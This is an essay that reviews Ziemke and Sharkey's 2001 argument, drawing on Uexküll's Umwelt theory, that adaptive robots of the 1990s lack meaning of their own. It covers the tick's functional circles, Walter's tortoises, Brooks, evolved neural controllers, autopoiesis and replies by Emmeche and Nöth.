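# Ziemke and Sharkey on Uexküll's Umwelt theory and whether robots have meaning of their own

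## Uexküll's theory of animal worlds and how it reached robotics, 1909 to 1991

*A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (2001), by the computer scientists Tom Ziemke and Noel Sharkey, applies Jakob von Uexküll's theory of animal perception to robots. Ziemke was then at the University of Skövde in Sweden and Sharkey at the University of Sheffield. They published the article in *Semiotica*, a journal of sign theory, in a special issue on Uexküll, an Estonian-born biologist (1864–1944). The title echoes *A stroll through the worlds of animals and men*, the English title of a short book Uexküll published in 1934. Uexküll held that each animal lives in its own world, which contains only what that animal can perceive and act on. Ziemke and Sharkey asked whether a robot can have such a world, and whether anything in it could mean something to the robot.

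When a small wheeled robot with distance sensors rolls towards a wall, its sensor readings rise, its wheels turn, and it heads off another way. Someone watching will say that it noticed an obstacle. Is the wall an obstacle to the robot, or only to the onlooker and to the engineer who wanted a robot that does not crash?

Semiosis is a process in which something serves as a sign to someone or something. Some definitions rule out robots from the start. The philosopher Charles Morris, for example, wrote in 1946 that a sign must be a sign to some organism. Computers plainly handle signs, but it is less clear whose signs they are. Peter Andersen and two colleagues argued in 1997 that a computer's use of signs presupposes a human's, since people write the programs and read the results. A robot at work is a harder case, because no person interprets the signals that pass from its sensors to its wheels.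 Ziemke and Sharkey use the phrase "first hand semantics" for what such a robot might have and an ordinary program lacks, which is meaning that signs have for the system using them and not only for its designers or observers.

### The tick's three circles

Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment", to mean the world as it exists for one animal. In the foreword to the 1934 book, translated into English as *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (2010), he divided the Umwelt into a *Merkwelt*, or perceptual world, and a *Wirkwelt*, or effect world. The first contains everything the animal perceives, and the second everything it brings about. He asked his readers to imagine a flowering meadow with a bubble around each creature in it. If they stepped inside one of the bubbles, many of the meadow's colours and shapes would vanish, and others would join up in ways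 no human visitor would have noticed.

The functional circle connects the two halves. A perceived cue triggers an action, and the action changes what the animal perceives next, usually by removing the cue. Uexküll drew the loop as a diagram in *Theoretical Biology* (1926). It runs from a feature of an outside object through the receptors to a part of the nervous system that registers cues, then to a part that organises actions, and out through the limbs back to the object. He insisted that the circle always closes, however slight the cue, so that even a faint smell of an enemy is enough to start a complete flight.

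His famous example is the female tick. She has no eyes and cannot hear, so after mating she climbs to the tip of a twig guided only by her skin's general sensitivity to light. She hangs there until a mammal passes underneath. The cue of the first circle is the smell of butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and the action is to let go and drop. She lands on hair, and its touch is the cue of the second circle. This cue displaces the smell and makes her run about until she reaches a bare patch. The warmth of the skin then takes over as the cue of the third circle, and the action is to bore in and drink. After this meal, her only one as an adult, she falls to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

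The circles don't always lead the tick to blood. If she smells the acid but lands on something cold, she climbs back up and waits again. Experimenters who offered ticks other liquids behind an artificial membrane found that they drank anything of the right temperature, and Uexküll concluded that ticks have no sense of taste. The tick needs blood, but blood is not part of her Merkwelt. Neither are deer, dogs or people, since she perceives all of them as the same smell, hair and warmth. Uexküll thought this poverty was an advantage, because an animal with three cues and three actions can hardly go wrong.

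Uexküll admitted that a physiologist could describe the tick's behaviour as a sequence of three reflexes, each with a measurable physical or chemical stimulus. But he thought the physiologist had not explained why only these three stimuli, out of the hundreds of effects a mammal's body produces, matter to the tick. For him it was enough that butyric acid is biologically important to the tick and that she acts on it; he did not ask what it smells like to her. So "meaning", for Uexküll, is primarily the part a cue plays in an animal's life, and pointing out that robots feel nothing is not enough to dismiss the idea of a robot's Umwelt.

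### A counterworld, not a mirror

In 1905 Uexküll wrote that sense organs select stimuli and pass on the information in them, as Brentari (2013) recounts in *How to make worlds with signs*. On that view, the tick's Umwelt would be roughly the ordinary world with most of it filtered out. By 1909, in a book on the Umwelt and inner world of animals, he had changed his mind. He now argued that the stimulus itself never gets into the nervous system. A quite different process takes its place there, and this process can serve only as a sign that something has struck the receptor, not as evidence of what that something is like. His argument had support from the physiologist Johannes Müller, who had shown that light, pressure and electric current all produce the same sensation of light when they act on the optic nerve.

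If the signs do not resemble their causes, an animal needs some other way to tell those causes apart. Brentari finds several in the 1909 book. Different stimuli can travel along different nerve paths, and simpler animals can treat different strengths of excitation as if they were different qualities. In higher animals, a group of stimuli also excites a particular spatial arrangement of fibres. This seems to bring back the idea of a picture in the head, and Uexküll did occasionally write of a "mirror world". But he also said that it makes no difference whether a circle outside corresponds to a circular or a triangular arrangement of fibres inside. The triangular arrangement works as long as the resulting behaviour suits circles. Uexküll therefore also called the nervous system's version of the outer world the "counterworld", which corresponds to the outer world without resembling it.

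Uexküll's theory runs the risk of what Brentari calls "species-specific solipsism". No animal can compare its signs with the things they stand for, so each species seems confined to its own signs. The functional circle partly answers this worry. A tick cannot compare a smell with the mammal it comes from, but if the tick drops onto a cold stone, the next cue does not arrive. Its signs do not have to be accurate copies as long as they lead to successful actions.

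### The watch and the triton

Uexküll's opponents thought that animals are machines. He replied that an animal is more like the operator of a machine, and that even its single cells are operators. The clapper of a bell does its job only when someone swings it in the right way, and it responds to heat, acid or an electric current like any other piece of metal. A muscle responds to all of these by contracting. This argument is weak as it stands, because a smoke alarm also responds in the same way to smoke, steam and a press of its test button, and nobody thinks it is alive.

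Uexküll's argument was stronger when he asked where a machine's organisation comes from. Ziemke and Sharkey draw his answers mainly from the 1928 edition of his theoretical biology and find three differences between organisms and machines. One is that an organism's history shapes its reactions. Uexküll borrowed this point from the embryologist Hans Driesch, who held that an animal's response to a stimulus depends on a "basis of reaction" that its past has built up. Uexküll added that such a basis can only grow, and that machines do not grow.

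Uexküll also held that an organism follows its own rule, while a machine follows rules that people put there and only people can change. He therefore called machines heteronomous, or governed from outside. In his phrase, machines act according to plans, whereas organisms are acting plans. He connected this difference with repair. An organism can repair an injury because it contains both its own rule and protoplasm, the living material needed to carry out the repair under that rule. A broken machine has neither, so a person has to fix it.

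Uexküll illustrated the remaining difference by comparing a pocket watch with a triton, an old name for a newt. A watchmaker first makes the hands, springs and cogs, then fits them onto a common centrepiece. Uexküll called this inward construction centripetal. The newt starts as a single cell, which becomes a gastrula (an early embryo of a few layers) and then puts out one organ bud after another. He called this outward growth from a germ centrifugal. Both processes follow a plan, but the newt's parts are never made separately and then assembled.

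Uexküll wrote of a specific life-energy in living tissue and rejected Darwin outright. Ziemke and Sharkey call the rejection of Darwin untenable, but they deny that Uexküll was a vitalist, someone who explains life by a special non-physical force. That denial is a little generous, because in *Theoretical Biology* he appealed to "super-mechanical regulation" by protoplasm and to rules outside space that control the animal body. The three differences between organisms and machines do not depend on these views. Embryos develop from single cells and wounds heal, whatever one thinks of life-energy. But his claims about machines describe what engineers could build in the 1920s, and a machine that changes with its past would refute at least the claim about history.

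### Loeb's forced movements and Walter's tortoises

Uexküll attacked the mechanist Jacques Loeb (1859–1924) by name. Both men opposed the psychologists who, after Darwin, credited insects with human motives, and both looked for the causes of behaviour in an animal's biology. Botanists had made good progress with tropisms, plant movements directed by light or gravity, and Loeb applied the term to animals to stress that their movement from place to place is forced in fundamentally the same way. J. J. Hammond built a device based on Loeb's theory that steered towards light, and Loeb counted its success as support for a mechanistic view of will and instinct.

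In 1940 Uexküll complained that Loeb's theory relied on a trick. Any action, however complicated, moves an animal nearer to some object or further from it, and Loeb had declared this change of distance to be the whole action. On those terms, Uexküll joked, a magnet shows positive "ferrotropism". The joke is fair as a comment on Loeb's descriptions, but it doesn't explain away Hammond's machine, which really did head for the light. If a device and an animal can make the same movement, we can't tell from the movement alone whether there is a subject behind it. This is as much a problem for Loeb's inference as for anyone who would credit the device with a world of its own.

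Between 1948 and 1950, William Grey Walter built two much livelier machines in Britain, the electronic tortoises Elmer and Elsie. Each had one photoelectric cell, one touch contact and a nervous system of a few miniature valves, relays and condensers. They moved constantly, approached moderate light, and backed away from obstacles, steep slopes and bright light. Their response to bright light depended on the state of the machine. When their batteries ran low, the bright light of their hutch attracted them, and they went in to recharge.

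Although Walter drew on ideas from Loeb's side of the quarrel, Ziemke and Sharkey judge that Walter's tortoises fit Uexküll's scheme better than most of the artificial intelligence (AI) produced in the next three decades. When a tortoise turns, the light reaching its photocell changes, and the new reading guides the next turn, forming roughly what Uexküll called a functional circle. Roboticists returned to this work in the 1980s, and Luc Steels, in *Intelligence with Representation*, names Walter's cybernetics among the inspirations for their work.

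### Symbols that only the designer could connect

AI became a named field in the mid-1950s and took the computer program as its model of the mind. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had prepared the way in 1943 by suggesting that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before risking them. Craik required the model to have a relational structure similar to that of the thing modelled, so it would mirror reality much more closely than Uexküll's counterworld. Most AI researchers then studied only the model and treated the body as a detail of implementation.

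A programmer of that period who used a symbol such as CHAIR had seen chairs, had a concept of them, and decided that this string of characters would stand for that concept. The program then combined the string with others according to rules. Ziemke and Sharkey reproduce a diagram by Georg Dorffner in which links run from things in the world to the designer's concepts, and from those concepts to the symbols in the machine. No link runs directly from the symbols to the things. John Searle argued in 1980 that purely computational systems lack intentionality, the capacity to be about something, because nothing causal ties their symbols to the world. In 1990 Stevan Harnad gave the difficulty its usual name, the symbol grounding problem. The problem is how symbols could have a meaning intrinsic to the system, rather than one supplied by the people who interpret them.

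Uexküll's theory helps explain what the program's symbols lacked. The signs in a tick's nervous system are part of a circle that connects a receptor to the legs, and the symbols had no place in such a circle. Resemblance cannot have been what was missing, since the tick's signs do not resemble anything either. Because the program had no senses or limbs, CHAIR could be a sign only to its designer.

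### Brooks borrows the Merkwelt

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that AI start again with the body. Under his "physical grounding hypothesis", an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, which is done by connecting it to the world through sensors and motors. Ziemke and Sharkey believe that he was also the first AI researcher to take inspiration directly from Uexküll. In papers of 1986 and 1991, he used Uexküll's term Merkwelt and argued that each kind of robot, with its distinctly nonhuman sensors, will have its own Merkwelt, as each animal species does. He saw no reason to expect the categories in AI programs, which came from human introspection, to suit a robot.

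His example was a program that might describe a chair as something one can sit or stand on. That description makes sense for a human but is probably empty for a robot on wheels, which can do neither. Uexküll had made the same observation about dogs. If a dog has a category of things to sit on, it may contain quite different objects. In *Theoretical Biology* he warned against putting human implements into an animal's world, because they disappear from it as soon as the human observer looks away.

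The robots ran on what Brooks called a subsumption architecture, layers of simple behaviours that work in parallel, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. Suppose a robot has to reach a light without hitting anything. One module drives it forward. A second overrides the first and turns the robot when a distance sensor detects an obstacle, and a third overrides the second and turns it towards the light when a light sensor responds. Each module resembles a functional circle, and the robot has no central map of the room.

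Critics disagreed about how much of traditional AI Brooks had done away with. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), a reply in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*, David Kirsh granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts has limited abilities. Müller's *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007) concluded that the real novelty was the absence of central control, and that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI. Neither point affects what Brooks took from Uexküll, because it can still be wrong to build human concepts such as "chair" into a robot's inner states, whether or not those states are called representations.

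Once switched on, such a robot dealt with its surroundings without help, and in that limited sense it was autonomous. But the original architecture left no room for learning. An engineer had decided in advance which sensor reading would lead to which movement and had ranked the modules by hand, so the robot would react to an obstacle the same way no matter how often it had met it. By Uexküll's standard, it had no history to react from and no rule of its own, so Ziemke and Sharkey class it as heteronomous. In the 1990s, roboticists tried to let learning and artificial evolution, rather than an engineer, shape how sensor readings led to movement.

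## What learning robots of the 1990s gained, in Uexküll's terms

Most of these roboticists put an artificial neural network between a robot's sensors and its wheels. The network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. Training changes the weights, but the engineer still chooses the sensors, the motors and usually the layout of the network.

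Ziemke and Sharkey describe such robots in Uexküll's vocabulary. To keep their sentences readable, they do not constantly put quotation marks around a robot's "experience", "perception" and "autonomy". They warn that they do not presuppose that robots really have these things, or that learning and evolution are the same processes in robots as in animals.

### A room without pictures

Ziemke and Sharkey start with an imagined robot on wheels, in a room with boxes on the floor and pictures on the walls. Its sensors detect infrared light reflected by nearby solid objects. Walls and boxes are therefore part of its Merkwelt, but the pictures are not, because the sensor readings are the same for a picture as for the wall behind it.

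Suppose the robot rolls towards a box. The sensors facing the box give higher readings, which pass from the network's input units through weighted connections to the output units, which set the wheel speeds. If training has gone well, one wheel turns faster than the other and the robot swings away. The box drops out of sensor range, the readings fall, and the network responds to the new cue by driving the robot forward. The action has removed the cue that triggered it, so the functional circle closes. If the robot also had a light sensor, the same network could contain another circle that steered it towards lamps.

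Ziemke and Sharkey say that walls and boxes mean "obstacle" to this robot and that their absence means "free space", provided the robot has the goal of moving about without collisions. The condition is needed because a wall is an obstacle only to something that is trying to get somewhere. Goals aren't needed to explain why the pictures are missing from the robot's world, which depends only on its sensors, or to see that a nearby wall makes it turn. In this example, the robot's goal comes from whoever trained the network.

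Learning without a body would not have been enough to form a functional circle. In the 1980s, researchers trained networks to put English verbs into the past tense and to pronounce written text. Those networks also learned their own weights, but people supplied the inputs and interpreted the outputs, much as they had for the symbol CHAIR in an older program. When a network controls a robot, its outputs affect its next inputs without anyone's help.

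### The same cue with a different past

By 1951, seven years after Uexküll's death, Walter had built a machine that learned. He added a learning circuit to one of his light-seeking tortoises and repeatedly blew a whistle when the light appeared. After a while the tortoise headed for the whistle as well. In separate experiments he paired the whistle with obstacle avoidance, and the tortoise learned to avoid the sound. The response faded if he kept blowing the whistle on its own. The tortoise's response to the whistle depended on its history, which Uexküll had thought impossible for a machine.

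Many of the later networks had a history only in the weaker sense that the robot's past changed their weights during training. These were feed-forward networks, in which values pass in one direction, from input to output. Once training stops, the same readings always produce the same movement, no matter what the robot did a moment ago. Thure von Uexküll, Jakob's son, called such a system a "trivial machine". A recurrent network also sends some of its values back to be used at the next step, so its response to a reading depends partly on earlier readings, even after training.

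Ziemke tested this difference on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot. The robot had to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. It could detect the boundary line only while crossing it, so anywhere else its sensors did not indicate which side it was on.

A toy calculation, far simpler than Ziemke's network, illustrates the problem. Let x be the reading of a sensor at the robot's front left, and let the robot turn by w × x, where w is a weight. A positive result means a turn to the right and a negative one a turn to the left. Outside the circle w is +1. An object on the left gives x = 0.8, so the result is +0.8 and the robot turns right, away from the object. Now add a line sensor whose reading b is 1 for the one step in which the robot crosses the line, and 0 at all other times. After each step the weight changes by this rule:

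new w = old w × (1 − 2b)

As long as b is 0, the weight stays the same. When the robot crosses the line into the circle, the weight is multiplied by −1, so w changes from 1 to −1. An identical object inside the circle still gives x = 0.8, but the result is now −0.8, and the robot turns left, towards the object. When the robot leaves the circle, crossing the line flips the weight back. A feed-forward network cannot do this, because x = 0.8 and b = 0 in both places, so its output must be the same in both. The weight flips only when the robot drives across the line, so if someone lifted the toy robot over it, the robot would go on avoiding the objects inside.

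A person wrote the toy's rule for flipping the weight, whereas Ziemke's robot acquired its solution through training. Ziemke and Sharkey attribute that solution to a second-order network, one whose feedback changes the weights. Ziemke and Thieme, in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism* (2002), describe what appears to be the same experiment but credit first-order networks, which feed back patterns of activity without changing the weights. The discrepancy matters little here, because in theory either kind of network can solve any task that the other can.

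Ziemke and Thieme also traced weight changes in detail in some experiments of their own, with a simulated Khepera in a T-shaped maze. In one task a light appeared on one side of the corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn to the other side. Part of the network turned sensor readings into motor values by the formula

o(t) = f(W(t) · i(t))

where i(t) is the list of readings at step t plus a constant 1, W(t) is the table of weights, and f squeezes each total into the range from 0 to 1. The weight on the constant, called a bias, sets what a motor tends to do when the sensors detect nothing. The rest of the network could replace W. If a "decision unit" reached 0.5, the network calculated a new table from its internal state; otherwise it kept the old one.

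With the light on the left, the decision unit stayed inactive, and the robot drove straight until the far wall of the junction made it turn right. With the light on the right, the unit became active after a few steps and the weights changed. The most important change was in the left motor's bias, which went from positive to negative. This evolved change was quite close to the flipped sign in the toy. The robot now tended to veer left, and it followed the left wall to the goal.

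Uexküll used the word "tone" for the character an object has for an animal because of how the animal uses it. Ziemke and Sharkey conclude that, for the robot in the circle experiment, the same stimulus takes on different functional tones in different contexts. This describes the stimulus's role fairly, but it doesn't imply that the robot stores a picture of where it has been. Ziemke and Thieme's hardest maze had two lights and two junctions. In three of its four situations, the robot changed its weights when it came up against a wall, not in response to the lights. Ziemke and Thieme say that such weights anticipate what the robot will do next and do not represent what it has seen. The weights are therefore closer to Uexküll's counterworld than to a mirror of the robot's surroundings.

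In their easiest maze, the robot had to turn towards the side on which the light had appeared, and it did so reliably. Its decision unit never became active, so it solved the task with a single fixed set of weights, reacting to walls and light as it met them. Anyone watching would have said that it remembered the light, so observers can mistake such reactions for memory.

### A toy car that changes its mind about a light

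Meeden (1996), in *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, varied the meaning of a cue over time rather than from place to place. The robot was a modified toy car in a box of about 1.2 by 0.6 metres, with a light in one corner. It had to approach the light until its sensors gave a maximum reading, then move away until they gave a minimum, and repeat this cycle without stopping or touching the walls.

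Nobody could have listed the correct wheel movement for every moment of this task, so Meeden used reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives only rewards and punishments. In some trials, one input unit indicated the current goal, with +1 for seeking the light and −1 for avoiding it. In others, that input was always zero, and the network had to keep track of the goal through its own internal feedback, because a medium light reading is the same whether the robot is approaching the light or moving away from it.

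Ziemke and Sharkey report that Meeden's robot formed an internal representation of its current goal, and they compare the effect with hunger, which changes what a piece of food means to an animal. Meeden's results support a more modest claim. Without the goal input, the networks still learned, but they did worse under both training methods. The comparison with hunger also leaves out where the goals came from. Meeden made the goal switch at the highest and lowest readings and set the scores. In one method, the robot gained 50 points for reaching a light goal and lost 2 for touching a wall and 4 for standing still.

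### Evolved cues

Artificial evolution needs even less instruction. Valentino Braitenberg explained the principle in 1984 with robots driving around on a table. Some fall off, and a person repeatedly picks up one of the remaining robots at random, copies it with small errors, and puts both back. Robots that stay on longest get copied most often, so the population gets better at staying on, even though no individual robot learns. In practice, a computer usually scores each controller on a task and copies the better ones with small random changes.

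In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (1998), Husbands, Smith and colleagues evolved the robot's cues along with its network. They fixed a white paper triangle and a white rectangle of the same width and height to a wall. The robot had to reach the triangle from random starting points while spotlights flickered. Its camera produced an image of about 1,250 pixels, and evolution determined which ones the network used. Successful controllers often used only two or three.

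Two pixels are enough to tell the triangle from the rectangle if the robot moves in the right way. In one strategy, one pixel lies above the other. As the robot turns towards the triangle, the lower pixel brightens clearly earlier than the upper one, because the triangle narrows towards the top. The rectangle produces no such delay. So the triangle is in the robot's Merkwelt about as much as the mammal is in the tick's. The robot responds to a particular order of brightening, which it produces by turning, and another white shape with a broad base would presumably work as well. Ziemke and Sharkey write that the robot had to avoid the rectangle, but Husbands and colleagues only required the robot to ignore it, so the rectangle needed no meaning of its own.

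These networks could also change their responses while running. Some units released a simulated gas that spread through the network and altered how strongly other units reacted to their inputs. Evolving a reliable controller took a median of 1,050 generations in one set of ten runs, compared with 3,000 in ten similar runs without the gas effects.

Ziemke and Sharkey call evolved signs such as these private to the robot, and say that people often find them hard to interpret. The signs were private in the sense that no person had chosen them and the robot did not need anyone to read them. Experimenters could still interpret them by analysing the network. Husbands and colleagues could explain how the robot used the two pixels to distinguish a triangle from a rectangle, even though they had not designed the method, and Ziemke and Thieme could follow their robot's decisions weight by weight.

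In 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved two Khepera robots against each other. The "predator" had a camera and had to touch the "prey", which had only short-range infrared sensors but could move faster. Selection depended on how long the predator took to make contact. Each robot was part of the other's surroundings, so a cue that worked against one generation of opponents might fail against the next, and a designer could not have fixed its meaning in advance. Some predators evolved to watch the prey and attack only when they had a realistic chance of catching it. Ziemke and Sharkey say that such a predator interpreted the prey's behaviour as a symptom of what the prey would do next. That describes well-timed attacks as a kind of mind-reading, which the timing alone cannot justify, just as the correct turn in the easy maze did not show that the robot remembered the light.

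### Signals that guide action and names that do not

From about the mid-1990s, researchers also let artificial agents develop signals for one another. These signals were supposed to be about the world as the agents themselves encountered it.

Angelo Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi (1998) simulated a population of agents living among edible and poisonous mushrooms. A neural network controlled each agent. It took in information about nearby mushrooms and signals from other agents, and produced movements and signals. An agent approaching a mushroom needed another agent to tell it whether the mushroom was edible. After 1,000 generations, the population had evolved a simple set of signals to do this. Agents continued to the mushroom after receiving one signal and turned away after receiving the other.

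Luc Steels and Paul Vogt (1997) used real robots, which roamed a small area containing objects. When two robots met, each turned a full circle to scan its surroundings, and they settled on something that both could detect, such as a box. If neither had a word for it, they made one up. If only one robot had a word, the other learned it, and if they had different words, one gave up its own. Over many meetings, a common vocabulary spread through the group. Steels and Vogt took a word's meaning to be the set of sensory features that went with it.

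Ziemke and Sharkey object that the robots used these words only to label things. They draw on the roboticist Erich Prem, who argued that such work still attaches internal labels to objects assumed to exist independently of the agent. They also quote Thure von Uexküll's remark that signs are "instructions to operate". The objection is sound for the way these robots used words. Unlike CHAIR, the words were connected to the world through the robots' own sensors, but they had only the perceptual half of a functional circle. Learning a new word for a box did not change how a robot behaved towards boxes, whereas a mushroom signal determined what the agent receiving it did next. The same robots could have used their words, for instance, to send one another to particular objects, and the objection would then no longer apply.

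### How far Uexküll's three differences still held

Ziemke and Sharkey use these experiments to argue that adaptive robots have three properties Uexküll had reserved for organisms. The best supported is a history that shapes reactions. The Khepera in the circle experiment reacted to an object differently depending on where the robot had been, and Walter's tortoise reacted to a whistle differently depending on what had accompanied the sound before. Neither robot's body grew, so Uexküll was wrong to think that only growth could produce a "basis of reaction".

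They also say that these robots use signs of their own, which bears on Uexküll's claim that machines are heteronomous. No person wrote the rule by which a robot identifies a triangle from two pixels, and no person has to interpret the pixels while the robot is running. Prem called this kind of independence "epistemic autonomy". It covers only part of what Uexküll meant by an organism's own rule. That rule also guided repair, and no robot in these experiments repaired its own body.

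Ziemke and Sharkey are most cautious about centrifugal, or outward, construction. Brooks had divided tasks among a controller's parts by hand. In some of Nolfi's and Ziemke's experiments, the controller instead began as a single mechanism and divided the task among its own parts as it adapted, which resembles a newt's development more than a watchmaker's work. A few researchers had extended the idea to bodies. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, for example, evolved the eyes of pursuing and fleeing agents together with the networks that used them, but only in simulation. The manufacturer K-Team built the Khepera's body from wheels, motors and sensors that existed as separate parts before assembly, like the hands and cogs of Uexküll's watch.

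## Why Ziemke and Sharkey denied robots meaning of their own, and the first replies

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the male's song. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built robots that approach the song as females do. *Robot models of cricket auditory behaviour*, by Webb and Reeve, describes one species' song as chirps of four 20-millisecond bursts at 4.7 kilohertz. According to the University of Edinburgh's project page, *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*, the team made the first robot from Lego. The second was a Khepera robot with specially built hearing circuits, and it could respond to the songs of real crickets. Reeve (2005) reports that robots in this series could locate a song in noise, preferred the song pattern of the right species and could tell competing singers apart.

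Ziemke and Sharkey used the Khepera version to criticise the many robotics researchers of their day who assumed that if a robot behaved like an animal, the processes inside the two were equivalent, or at least might be. The robot cricket behaves much like a real one, but they point out that nobody would suggest it follows the song in order to mate. Uexküll used the term "life-task" for what an animal's own make-up requires it to do to live and reproduce. Following the song is part of the female cricket's life-task, but the robot has no life-task, so its behaviour is meaningful only to the people watching.

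Walking to the song benefits the cricket or, as Ziemke and Sharkey add in brackets, her species, while the robot gains nothing by reaching the loudspeaker. This difference does not depend on what the cricket thinks or feels, since she can walk towards the song without any idea of offspring.

### Living systems make themselves

Ziemke and Sharkey drew on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela to explain why organisms have life-tasks and robots do not. Maturana and Varela had been developing a theory of living systems since the late 1960s, apparently without knowing Uexküll's work. They called living systems autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system keeps its own organisation constant, whereas a thermostat keeps a temperature constant. This organisation is the network of processes that produces the system's parts, which in turn keep the network going. In a cell, for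 example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting molecules together. The cell constantly replaces its molecules but remains the same cell as long as this network continues.

Cars and robots are allopoietic, meaning that outside processes make their parts and their own activity produces something other than themselves. A car engine turns the wheels but doesn't make pistons. Ziemke and Sharkey see much the same distinction here that Uexküll drew between the watch and the newt. By this standard, a robot is heteronomous even if it moves around all day without help.

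Their argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. A sign has meaning for the system using it only if its use serves that system's own life-task.
2. An organism has a life-task from the beginning. It starts as a single living cell that already maintains itself, and it remains a viable whole at every stage of its growth. Both the drive to grow and the means of growing belong to it.
3. A robot's adaptation "starts and ends with a bunch of physical parts and a computer program". A person chooses the task, starts the process and scores the results.
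4. No sign processes take place within a robot's body. In a living body they go on constantly, and biologists in Uexküll's tradition call them endosemiosis. Muscles and joints keep sending the brain signs of their state, from which it forms a "counterbody", the centre of Uexküll's counterworld. The parts of a robot's body affect one another only mechanically, apart from supplying the controller with readings and carrying out its commands.
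5. Nothing in the robot itself therefore makes a response right or wrong. An organism has to take in the materials it needs, and it has interpreted a sign correctly if it succeeds. A robot takes in no such materials, so only a designer or observer can judge its success.
6. Training cannot put this right. Growth preserves the autonomy an organism already has and does not create it, so autonomy "cannot from the outside be 'put' into a system" that lacks it.

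Ziemke and Sharkey conclude that it is "highly questionable" whether anything has meaning for "today's robotic systems" themselves, referring to the robots of the 1990s. They do not call it impossible. But they also say that the attempt to give artefacts autonomy through self-organisation is "doomed to fail", which, if true, would rule out later robots as well. The cautious conclusion fits their closing pages better, where they hope that Uexküll's ideas will help researchers looking for more lifelike ways to build robots.

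### What the argument depends on

The step about sign processes in the body is the easiest to drop from the argument, because it describes a shortcoming of particular robots. The state of the battery in Walter's tortoises already changed how they responded to bright light, and engineers could add many more such connections between the parts of a robot's body.

The claim about outside judges needs qualifying, because a standard can come from outside and still operate inside. The tick did not choose her three cues either; she inherited them. A better way to distinguish her from the tortoise is by what happens when each stops working. A tortoise with a flat battery stops running but stays intact, and someone can recharge it a year later. When the chemistry of a living cell stops for good, the cell falls apart, because that chemistry also kept it in repair.

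The argument therefore depends mainly on its first step, which ties meaning to a life-task. Ziemke and Sharkey take this premise from Uexküll, who held that the meaning of a cue was the part it played in an animal's life. No experiment on a robot's behaviour could refute this premise, since the robot cricket already behaves as it should. Anyone who thinks that meaning has another source, such as the shared use of words, can accept everything Ziemke and Sharkey say about cells and still reject their conclusion.

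Autopoiesis also doesn't fully explain Ziemke and Sharkey's cricket example. Mating does nothing to maintain the female's body, and a cricket that never mates is just as much a self-producing system. If the song means something to her because it leads to offspring, then her life-task includes more than maintaining herself, and the theory of autopoiesis, as they present it, does not explain where the rest comes from.

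The last step of Ziemke and Sharkey's argument raises a question about the origin of life, which they do not discuss. Every organism alive today gets its autonomy from a parent that already had it, but this line of descent goes back to the first cells, which formed from lifeless matter. If a system could be autonomous only by already containing autonomy, those cells could never have formed.

A narrower version of the step is still defensible. Autonomy arose in the first cells when lifeless chemicals began to produce and maintain a network of their own, without anyone adding it from outside. Training a finished robot's controller doesn't start such a process, since the wheels and motors stay as the factory made them. But this version of the argument doesn't rule out an engineer setting up conditions in which a self-producing system forms.

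### Experience and final goals

The same issue of *Semiotica* contained two other papers on robots and the Umwelt. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, defines an Umwelt as a world that an animal experiences. This makes the question harder than it was for Uexküll's tick, because Uexküll had set aside what butyric acid smells like to the tick.

Emmeche first presents the argument that Walter's robot tortoise Elmer has an Umwelt because it has a functional circle and an Umwelt requires nothing more. He answers that the same reasoning would give an Umwelt to the governor of a steam engine, which reduces the fuel supply when the flywheel turns too fast. Defenders of the robot can reply that he has merely restated his intuition and made the criterion for an Umwelt something inside the animal that nobody can check. He concedes that this is fair "in a sense", but denies that a science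 of experience has to accept only criteria that an outside observer can apply.

Emmeche then asks how we know that animals have experiences. I know that I have them, and I infer that a dog does too because it resembles me. Biology supports the analogy, because the dog's brain and mine evolved from the same organ in a common ancestor. Emmeche extends this reasoning even to the tick, but not to robots, which share no ancestor with us. He therefore holds that even fully autonomous behaviour would not justify crediting a robot with an Umwelt. The lack of shared ancestry is a good reason not to credit robots with one, but it isn't evidence that they experience nothing.

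Emmeche bases this on his view that the signs in an animal's Umwelt always have a felt side. The philosopher Charles Peirce called a quality that serves as a sign, such as a feeling of red, a "qualisign". Emmeche does not believe that artefacts can have qualisigns, but he adds that whether they can depends on their materials and organisation. He argues that the sign processes in a living cell can take place only in the cell's own highly specific molecules. He leaves open whether someone could build a device from other materials with the same flexibility.

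Emmeche thinks existing robots are only partly "situated", a word roboticists used for machines that deal directly with their surroundings. Such a robot can learn to move carefully, but it cannot experience what is around it. He suggests that an animal's experience may help to organise its movements, so a robot without experience may never move as gracefully as a higher animal. He calls this claim "not yet proven and maybe in principle unverifiable". He seems right that it may be unverifiable, because if someone built a robot as graceful as a cat, one person could conclude that it had experiences and another that grace does not need them.

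In *UMWELTS and Artificial Devices*, a response to a 1999 version of the paper, Gudwin attributed the whole question to discomfort with applying biological concepts to artificial devices. Emmeche admits that his immediate intuition was against robots having an Umwelt, though he does not base his argument on it.

The other paper was *Semiosis and the umwelt of a robot* (Nöth, 2001). Ziemke (2002), in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, reports four similarities that Nöth found between robots and organisms. Both sense only part of their surroundings, process stimuli selectively, can have internal representations of their Umwelt, and have separate parts for perceiving and acting. Nöth took these similarities to support the view that robots have an Umwelt in Uexküll's sense, a stronger claim than Emmeche would accept.

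Even so, Nöth denied that a machine can have its ultimate goal within itself. He argued that its objectives are set by the engineer who designs it and the user who switches it on and off, so its signs ultimately refer to purposes outside it, a kind of sign use he called "alloreferential". The switch adds little to this argument, since an anaesthetist can switch a patient's behaviour off and on again without the patient's goals becoming the anaesthetist's. The engineer's role matters more, but it comes down to the question about inherited standards again. If an origin outside the system were enough to disqualify a goal, the tick's goals would be in doubt too.

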